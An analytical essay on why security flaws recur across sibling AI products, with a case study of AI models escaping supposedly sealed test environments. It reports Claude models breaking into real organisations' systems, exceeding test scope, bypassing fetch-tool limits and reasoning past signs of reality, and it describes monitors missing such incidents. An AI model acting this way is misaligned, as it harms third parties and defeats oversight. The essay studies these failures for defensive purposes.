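Two products can have the same flaw without one having inherited it from the other. Windsurf and Antigravity both had the GhostApproval flaw, but so did Claude Code, which is not a modified code editor. Showing that Antigravity inherited its flaw from Windsurf would require tracing the faulty code in both products to a common source.

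The same caution applies to a recent set of browser flaws. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 29 October that flaws in VS Code and Codex let a single file read everything on a developer's disk. Neither product had a fix at the time. Microsoft would need to know whether the VS Code flaw was in its own code or in a library before it could say who else needed a warning.

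When developers make the same design mistake independently, a list of libraries or a record of copied code won't show that their products share a flaw. GuardFall's filters are the clearest example, because the agents used different code and sometimes different methods. Plugin4Shell also seems to fit, since AIR describes a design error that each company made, and Gemini CLI's version worked differently. The warning has to describe the mistake so that developers of other products recognise it, such as "the program checks a command before the shell has interpreted it".

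An outside researcher can send that warning privately to the makers of every product known to have the flaw, as AIR did. A public notice is still needed to reach developers the researcher has never heard of. A reusable test makes the notice more useful, because developers can run it without first deciding whether their design resembles the one described. Adversa AI published its test cases for this purpose and suggests running them before each release, but warns that an agent that passes them all may still be unsafe.

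## Case: internet access in Anthropic's model tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests two days later. Within another day, it had found that Claude had also broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic restricted which tests could reach the internet and monitored them more closely, so the fix was a safety measure rather than a code patch. It started with tests of hacking ability and took eleven weeks to extend these measures to the rest of its internal tests. Several incidents came to light months after they happened, so it matters whether a date marks when an incident happened or when it was discovered.

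| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of three similar incidents happens; Anthropic begins a company-wide security effort |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a separate incident in its own tests |
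| August | Anthropic finds transcripts that its first search had missed |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes new isolation, monitoring and rules for partners |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 9 October | Anthropic discloses less serious cases and suspends live internet access for internal tests |

### Tests that were supposed to be sealed off

AI companies test how well a model can attack computer systems to choose suitable safeguards before releasing it. In this case, the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic ran the tests without the filters that stop its released models from carrying out attacks, because they would hide what the model could do. Testing without the filters is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

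Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, left those environments connected to the internet while the instructions told Claude they were not. Claude then got into the systems of three real organisations by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet made contact with the third.

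The AISI incident had a different immediate cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its normal practice but no longer is. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

A narrow description of the first cause is "the partner's environment had internet access by mistake", which suggests checking every connection that was meant to be closed. That would have fixed Irregular's tests but not AISI's. A broader description that covers both is that a model without its usual safeguards could reach real systems, and nothing stopped it when it left the scope of the test.

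### A security effort that left out the tests

Anthropic had been strengthening its security for months by then. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

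Anthropic writes that "what this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all," meaning tests of its models. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally only run automated reviews afterwards on a sample of transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions during a run). The tests had relied largely on one layer of defence for containment, the configuration of the environment.

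Anthropic already had a rule that would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents, but applied it only to its own clusters and not to its partner's environments. The April effort began too late to prevent the January incident, and perhaps too late to prevent the earliest of the other three. But neither company discovered the open connection until late July, after most of the teams reassigned to the security effort had finished.

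Anthropic also maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the July disclosures, because the incidents took place in a third party's environment. That is true in a narrow sense, but the partner was running Anthropic's unreleased models with safeguards removed, so its environment needed at least as much protection as Anthropic's own. Anthropic had accepted this in July, when it wrote that test environments increasingly need "the same security standard as any other system our models run in".

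### What the August measures covered

The measures that Anthropic described on 31 August varied a great deal between settings.

| Setting | Measures by 31 August |
|---|---|
| Internal cybersecurity tests | Briefly paused, then resumed with live blocking and, for high-risk tests, stronger isolation |
| Partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Paused, then resumed under new rules |
| Higher-risk training environments | Paused for several weeks; most training had resumed with live monitoring, but some environments were still paused |
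| Other internal tests of unreleased models | Automated search of recent transcripts |
| Everyday internal use of agents | Monitoring after the event extended to most remaining uses |

The live system is a classifier, a program that labels actions as permitted or suspect. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Searching old transcripts can reveal a problem only after the model has acted.

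Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, so a monitoring classifier that interferes with those rewards could teach the model to avoid the classifier. Anthropic modified the classifier for use in training to avoid creating that incentive.

Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity, and found various configuration mistakes that models had used. None had led to a break-in outside the test environment. The mistakes were further instances of the same general problem, and Anthropic was still correcting them at the end of August.

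The rules for partners cover more than closing the connection. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model's own API, and the partner must verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable, because models often look for other routes when the intended one doesn't work. A monitor must be able to stop a run that goes out of scope. If a test needs internet access, as AISI's did, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope runs.

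Another rule requires every prompt to state what the model may and may not do, as an instruction rather than a claim about the environment. If someone has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false and may encourage the model to treat real systems as simulated, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

Anthropic's later experiments suggest that this rule helps but isn't enough. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes replaying parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay within the named systems. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A clear instruction at the start might have kept the model from choosing a harmful plan, though the replays did not test this. But partners would be unwise to depend on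 that instruction once a run was under way, since the original run had more than 1,800 actions.

The rules applied to organisations testing unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Some partners also had access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards even outside tests. Anthropic was still preparing rules for those partners.

### How the first search missed an incident

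In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs and published the result within a week of starting.

The July search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. The transcripts included the fourth incident, which happened in January during another test by the same partner. That test had the same mistaken internet access, so the incident was a close variant of the first three. The July search had failed on recall, the share of real cases that a search finds, and its large total could not show this.

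As of July, the earliest known incident was from April. The January case showed that a model had been able to reach real systems from a supposedly sealed test at least three months before that, and that Anthropic had taken about seven months to find out.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. The larger set included training environments, the logs of agents working for other agents, and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

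This is much better evidence than the July search provided. Finding the known cases again is a sensible check, but four cases can't establish high recall. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, the search's true recall could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. They weren't random, since Anthropic knew about them before the search began. The search also depended on the first scan, because Claude reviewed only what that scan had flagged.

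### Why sealing the tests was not enough

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements.

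Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded, partly from this comparison, that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

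The new diagnosis matters for the fix because a model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the system monitoring it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the live blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour. But the newer monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes. Anthropic relied partly on after-the-fact monitoring for everyday internal use, although its most autonomous agents also had sandboxes or live classifiers.

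Newer models don't remove the need for containment either. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

### The October suspension

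Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a wider group of cases on 9 October. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and got around the limits on its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the earlier incidents.

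These cases don't contradict the result of September's search, which ruled out further incidents of similar or greater severity but not less severe unintended actions on the internet.

They also don't show that the August measures failed. Some of the events happened before the July pause, so the problem with those is that they were discovered late. The AISI incident was public before Anthropic announced its rules for partners, so the fuller account published on 23 October is not evidence that those rules failed.

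Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests in July because the known incidents had come from them, but an earlier pause would not have prevented many of these cases. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, notes that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and form filling. None of these tasks called for an attack, but a model doing them could still reach a real website and ignore a restriction there.

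Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to PyTorchKR, the suspension covered all internal evaluations and was to last until Anthropic had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. It was the first restriction to apply to every internal test regardless of subject, and it came 78 days after the company stopped its cybersecurity tests.

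The suspension did not cover everyday internal use, although some of the October cases came from there. Partners' cybersecurity tests remained under their own rules, which allow internet access in some circumstances. Testing without the live web also makes the results less informative about how a model will behave when customers connect it to real websites. According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledged that people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day. Employees who use agents for web research need internet access, so in their case Anthropic has to rely on the model's training and on monitors that can stop an action in time.

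## Why organisations let the same flaw return

Most of the flaws in the five cases were of a familiar type. When He and colleagues closely examined six MCP vulnerabilities, they found that none required a new attack technique. Somebody, often at the same company, usually knew how to prevent the mistake, but that knowledge did not reach the next tool's developers or did not lead to a fix there.

| Case | What the siblings shared | What went wrong | Who could have fixed every instance | Evidence for the cause |
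|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers and SDKs | Owner and protocol | The project fixed some servers and SDKs months before others | The MCP project, except in outside libraries | Inferred from public notices |
| ChatGPT's apps and agents | Owner and, in some products, a link check | Some products lacked the check, and the check had gaps | OpenAI | Mostly inferred |
| Claude's upload and fetch tools | Owner | Anthropic launched a product with a known leak, and its limits allowed unsafe destinations | Anthropic | Partly documented by Anthropic |
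| Rival coding agents | Design | Companies made the same mistake separately, and some did not repair it | Nobody | Documented for Google's refusal, otherwise inferred |
| Anthropic's model tests | Owner of the models under test | Rules for Anthropic's own clusters did not cover its partners' tests | Anthropic, by setting conditions for access to its models | Documented by Anthropic |

In four of the five cases, one organisation could have fixed all or nearly all of the instances, so a lack of authority explains little except among the coding agents. The other causes are harder to establish because companies rarely publish why they missed something, and Anthropic's accounts give only its own version of events. All five cases are also failures. A company that quietly fixed every sibling would seldom make the news, so these cases can show that a cause is plausible but not how common it is.

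### One owner, two release dates

Even when a company has finished a fix, it may not deliver it to all its products at the same time. The best measurement comes from a 2015 study by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues. *The Attack of the Clones* traced how patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows programs spread across 8.4 million computers. It used five years of data from customers of the security company Symantec who had agreed to share information about the programs on their machines.

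Eighty of the vulnerabilities were in code that two of the programs shared.

| Programs | Owner | Shared flaws | Which patch came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox and Thunderbird | Mozilla | 69 | Firefox, or both on the same day |
| Chrome and Safari | Google and Apple | 7 | Chrome six times, Safari once |
| Flash Player and Adobe Reader | Adobe | 3 | Flash Player, or both on the same day |
| Chrome and Firefox | Google and Mozilla | 1 | Chrome |

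The two patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days. They came out on the same day for only seven flaws, all in pairs of products owned by one company. Mozilla and Adobe each owned both products in a pair and could have patched them together, but they released the patches on different days for 65 of the 72 flaws in those pairs. Neither company had to search for a variant, since its two products used the same code.

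An 11-day gap is long enough to matter because an attacker can study the first patch to work out how to attack the other program. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to the first record of an exploit was 19 days. The study does not establish why the dates differed. One suspected reason was the work of testing a patch in several versions of a program, but programs with several versions did not have noticeably longer delays.

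The figures mostly describe Mozilla, and automatic updates have become more common since then. The figures also cover only flaws that both programs' developers eventually patched, so they measure the patch gap and leave out siblings that nobody repaired.

### Missing inventories and missing owners

A flaw can return because a company forgets that it has a tool and so doesn't check it. The best evidence for this cause comes from Anthropic's model tests. Anthropic has acknowledged that its security effort overlooked tests run by partners and that its first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts.

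A missing inventory explains the other cases less well. OpenAI almost certainly knew it was releasing a macOS app, and the MCP project knew which SDKs were its own, so both could have listed the siblings in minutes. Outsiders can't see whether anyone had the job of checking each one when a report came in.

Research on code ownership mostly does not identify who must act when a sibling tool has a flaw. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025) cites a review that found 28 definitions of ownership. For example, under one common definition, a developer's ownership of a component is their share of the changes made to it. Under another, the owner is whoever wrote most of the lines.

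Even for ordinary bugs, studies of code ownership conflict. *Code Ownership in Open-Source AI Software Security* (2023) describes earlier research in which counting a component's minor contributors improved defect predictions by about 20%, and other research that disagreed about whether ownership was related to failures. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) tested ownership measures at the company Brightsquid and found that they predicted code quality poorly. The researchers suggest that testing, team skills and how a company prioritises requests may matter more.

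Studies of how developers feel about ownership are somewhat more relevant. According to *A Mosaic of Perspectives*, team members are more likely to feel jointly responsible for their code if they understand the wider system and have contributed to it. Isolated knowledge, a growing codebase and pressure to deliver can weaken that feeling. All three are plausible at a fast-growing AI company, but the research does not show that they cause developers to overlook sibling tools when they fix a flaw. The idea that a named owner would have prevented these cases is therefore reasonable but largely untested.

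### Reports that stay with one product

A security team can know about every tool and still treat a flaw report as concerning only the tool it names. The ChatGPT apps fit this explanation well, since OpenAI released the macOS app without the link check that already protected the website. The MCP project's staggered notices about DNS rebinding look similar. In both cases the evidence is the order of events, which would be the same if someone had found the sibling flaw early and given it a low priority.

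A report about another company's models prompted Anthropic to review its own tests in July. This is a counterexample because Anthropic looked well beyond the product named in the report, although its first search was incomplete.

AI coding agents have a similar problem. In *PRECEPT* (2026), agents fixed 85.7% of the vulnerabilities they were given, then worked on later tasks where the same class of flaw was possible. In a new session, they introduced that class again in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% without any earlier fix, so having made the repair gave almost no protection.

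Keeping the fix in the same session lowered the recurrence rate by about 20 percentage points on closely related tasks but did not help on a different family of tasks with the same CWE number. A note the agent wrote to itself had the same limitation. Guidance restated for the specific type of code worked better, reducing recurrence to 16.7% with little loss of working code. More general guidance was less effective.

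These results suggest a practical problem for companies whose agents write much of their code, though they concern AI models and so don't explain why human teams miss siblings. An agent that repairs the hypothetical file reader may repeat the mistake when it next works on the code-repository tool, unless someone explains the lesson in terms that fit that tool. A broad description of the root cause is useful for finding siblings, but it may be too vague to prevent new ones.

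### Flaws that companies classify away

This cause is the best documented, because companies often tell researchers why they are closing a report. OpenAI and Anthropic each closed a report from Rehberger as a model safety issue, and Anthropic said it was expected behaviour for the MCP SDKs to launch commands. Once a company has classified a flaw this way, nobody has much reason to look for it in other products.

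But something other than the wrong classification must account for most of the delay in the upload case, because Anthropic reversed its decision within days and the route stayed open in Claude.ai for months. Wrong classification doesn't explain the DNS rebinding flaws or Plugin4Shell at Anthropic and OpenAI either, since the organisations accepted those reports and released fixes.

Such classifications are not always wrong. The MCP maintainers had a good argument that the application should decide which commands to launch. But He and colleagues point out that if protection is left to applications, the same class of flaw will recur independently in many projects, while a fix in the SDK would help all of them for little extra effort.

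Rehberger has proposed a broader explanation, the "normalization of deviance". Willison (2025) explains in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term for organisations that relax a safety rule, get away with it, and gradually make the lower standard part of their culture. In her account of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, NASA repeatedly accepted worse performance from the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets over a period of years, judging each new problem against what it had accepted the time before.

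Willison fears that companies will not take prompt injection seriously until it causes a large and visible loss. Anthropic launched Cowork with a leak it already knew about, which resembles the pattern Vaughan described. Its reaction in July 2026 is also consistent with Willison's fear, because it stopped its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's models had broken into a real company.

Vaughan supported her account with NASA's internal records, but no comparable records are public for any AI company. Cowork's developers may have judged the leak against an ever lower standard, or they may not have known about it. Standards have also risen in some of these products, including Claude's fetch tool and ChatGPT's link check. Normalization of deviance is worth looking for in a company's records, but it remains a hypothesis about these cases.

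### Products that outrun their reviewers

Anthropic has documented this problem in its training environments, the practice tasks it uses to train models. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Staff had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged, and faulty environments accumulated faster than staff could remove or repair them. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for roughly a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repair.

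Speed was only part of the problem, and slowing down would not have fixed the rest. Anthropic found that reviewers had also dismissed some real faults as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

This evidence also bears only indirectly on the five cases. The incidents happened in tests, not in training. Anthropic suspects that flaws in training made its models more willing to take harmful actions, but the open internet connection came from a misunderstanding with a partner. Hurried releases are a plausible explanation for Cowork and ChatGPT's macOS app, but only the timing supports it. Hurried releases can't explain why the upload route in Claude.ai stayed open, because Anthropic had already released that product and needed only to repair it.

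A shortage of engineers could cause both problems, since the people who review new products may also have to repair old ones. Shi and colleagues found that repairs to MCP servers are often substantial. A company with a dozen sibling tools may therefore face a dozen large repairs.

### Code that nobody looks after

A shared flaw can go unfixed when everyone expects someone else to act. In 2015, the security company FoxGlove raised the alarm about a flaw that many open-source projects shared. According to Naked Security (2017), people assumed that the affected projects would fix their code, but many did not. Attackers later used the flaw in ransom attacks on a Baltimore hospital and San Francisco's transport agency.

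In March 2016 a researcher at Google noticed the lack of activity and began updating the projects herself. She recruited colleagues, but the work kept growing because they also had to patch other projects that depended on the original ones. Outsiders could do this only because the code was open, and nobody outside Microsoft could have repaired one of its closed products in the same way.

Neglected code explains few of the five failures. Gemini CLI is the clearest example, because Google left Plugin4Shell unrepaired in a product it was retiring. The MCP project's example servers fit in part, since the project declines vulnerability reports for them but did fix several flaws. ChatGPT, Claude and Anthropic's tests all had active developers throughout. Neglect may explain more failures among the thousands of small MCP servers, some of whose owners never answered researchers' reports.

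### Warnings between companies

AIR privately warned all four makers about Plugin4Shell, so the case is a good test of whether companies need a better way to warn one another. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have fixed their products, and a lack of warning can't explain the response of the other two.

A lack of warnings better explains flaws in products that researchers have never examined, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published an advisory that other developers could have learned from.

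Public warnings can work quickly, as OpenAI's disclosure in July did. Anthropic then encouraged other AI companies to do reviews like its own. But people may not use the information in a warning. Rehberger's 2023 warning about leaks through a choice of addresses did not prevent similar leaks later in either ChatGPT or Claude.

### When a narrow fix is reasonable

During an attack, speed matters more than completeness. Nappa and colleagues found that when the first exploit appeared, typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had received the patch. A company that holds back a finished patch while it searches for variants leaves computers exposed for longer.

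Broad changes also break things, and they are harder to test and reverse than small repairs. Dumitraș (2015), a co-author of that study, describes a conflict between updating quickly for security and keeping software reliable by taking care not to break other programs that depend on the old behaviour. Turning on DNS rebinding protection by default could stop a legitimate server from accepting requests under an unusual name, so the maintainers of an SDK with many users have reason to test such a change first.

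False alarms take time to read, and if most of a search's matches are harmless, reviewers may start to dismiss the real flaws too. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed real faults in training environments, and the company now wants more precise checks and stricter rules for dismissing an alarm.

Finally, sibling tools can differ in ways that make a copied fix useless. Anthropic designed Cowork's proxy for a different environment from Claude.ai's, and a Plugin4Shell repair copied from Claude Code might have checked the code too early in Gemini CLI. A team that copies a fix without understanding such differences could wrongly believe it has solved the problem.

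These are good reasons to release a narrow fix first, but weaker reasons to close the report afterwards. They also don't account well for the long delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company has said publicly that it delayed a fix because of the risk of breaking something.

### What the CISA pledge asks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) invites makers of business software to sign its *Secure by Design Pledge*, which has seven goals, including reducing whole classes of vulnerability. A company that signs chooses at least one class and makes a good-faith effort to reduce it across its products over the following year. Lord, Cable and Zabierek's *Categorically Unsafe Software* lists directory traversal (also called path traversal) among the classes that CISA wants companies to eliminate.

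CISA suggests giving developers "building blocks", shared functions that make a particular mistake impossible or much harder to make. For the invented company, this would mean one correct folder check that all its tools use, instead of each team writing its own. This goes further than NIST's advice to review software for similar flaws, because it also protects future tools.

Signers of the pledge also agree to label the type of flaw accurately in each CVE record and to publish records promptly for serious flaws that customers must act on. Better labels would make sibling flaws somewhat easier to connect. CISA warns that a company's CVE count may rise at first as the company works through a class of flaw, but says this should be seen as a success if the class becomes rarer in the long run.

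Hundreds of companies have signed CISA's pledge, but it is voluntary, and CISA neither enforces it nor checks whether signers keep it. A company can also meet the goal by choosing a class of vulnerability that is easy to reduce and leaving harder ones alone.

### What the EU will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, binds companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Under Article 13, a company that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with it in its own product. If the company has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer.

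If the document importer's team found a mistake in the library it shares with the file reader, Article 13 would require the team to tell the library's maintainers and give them any repair it had written. The maintainers could then release the repair to everyone who uses the library. But this duty does not require the team to warn the makers of other products that contain the library, or the makers of tools that repeat the same design without sharing any code.

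According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's final guidance, a company need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the component no longer has a maintainer. The second exception is hard to avoid, since there is nobody to tell, but it leaves other users of abandoned code without a warning.

Other parts of the Act are relevant to siblings within one company. Products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. Companies must list at least the main components of each product and test its security regularly. According to Addleshaw Goddard, companies should, under the guidance, regularly consider whether newly discovered vulnerabilities require them to update their tests. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring variant analysis, but it concerns the tests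 for each product and does not explicitly require a company to search all its other products for the same flaw.

The Act's ban on known vulnerabilities might have affected a launch like Cowork's if the Act had applied and a regulator had decided that a flaw reported in one product counted as known in the next. But the Act lets companies release unfinished software for a limited testing period if they clearly label it as non-compliant. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, so it might have qualified with that label.

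The Act also requires a company to publish information about a vulnerability once a fix is available. The company may delay if publication would be too risky, but only until users have had a chance to install the fix. This requirement would have put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose Plugin4Shell sooner. "Users" here appears to mean users of the repaired product, and the Act does not clearly allow a company to stay quiet to protect a rival's customers.

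The Act covers only some agents. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it applies to software a person installs, but generally not to a service used only through a web browser unless that service supports an installed product. The Act would probably cover ChatGPT's macOS app, and might cover the servers the app depends on, but it probably would not cover a similar assistant that existed only as a website.

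Most of these duties, including Article 13, apply from 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, companies have already had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. Researchers found most of the flaws in the five cases without evidence of an attack, so this duty would seldom have applied to them.

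The reporting duty covers products already on sale, but the rest of the Act will apply to products released before December 2027 only if the company substantially modifies them after that date. A security update does not usually count as such a modification. An agent tool released in 2026 that receives only routine repairs could therefore remain outside Article 13 for as long as people use it, even if a newer sibling with the same code has to comply.
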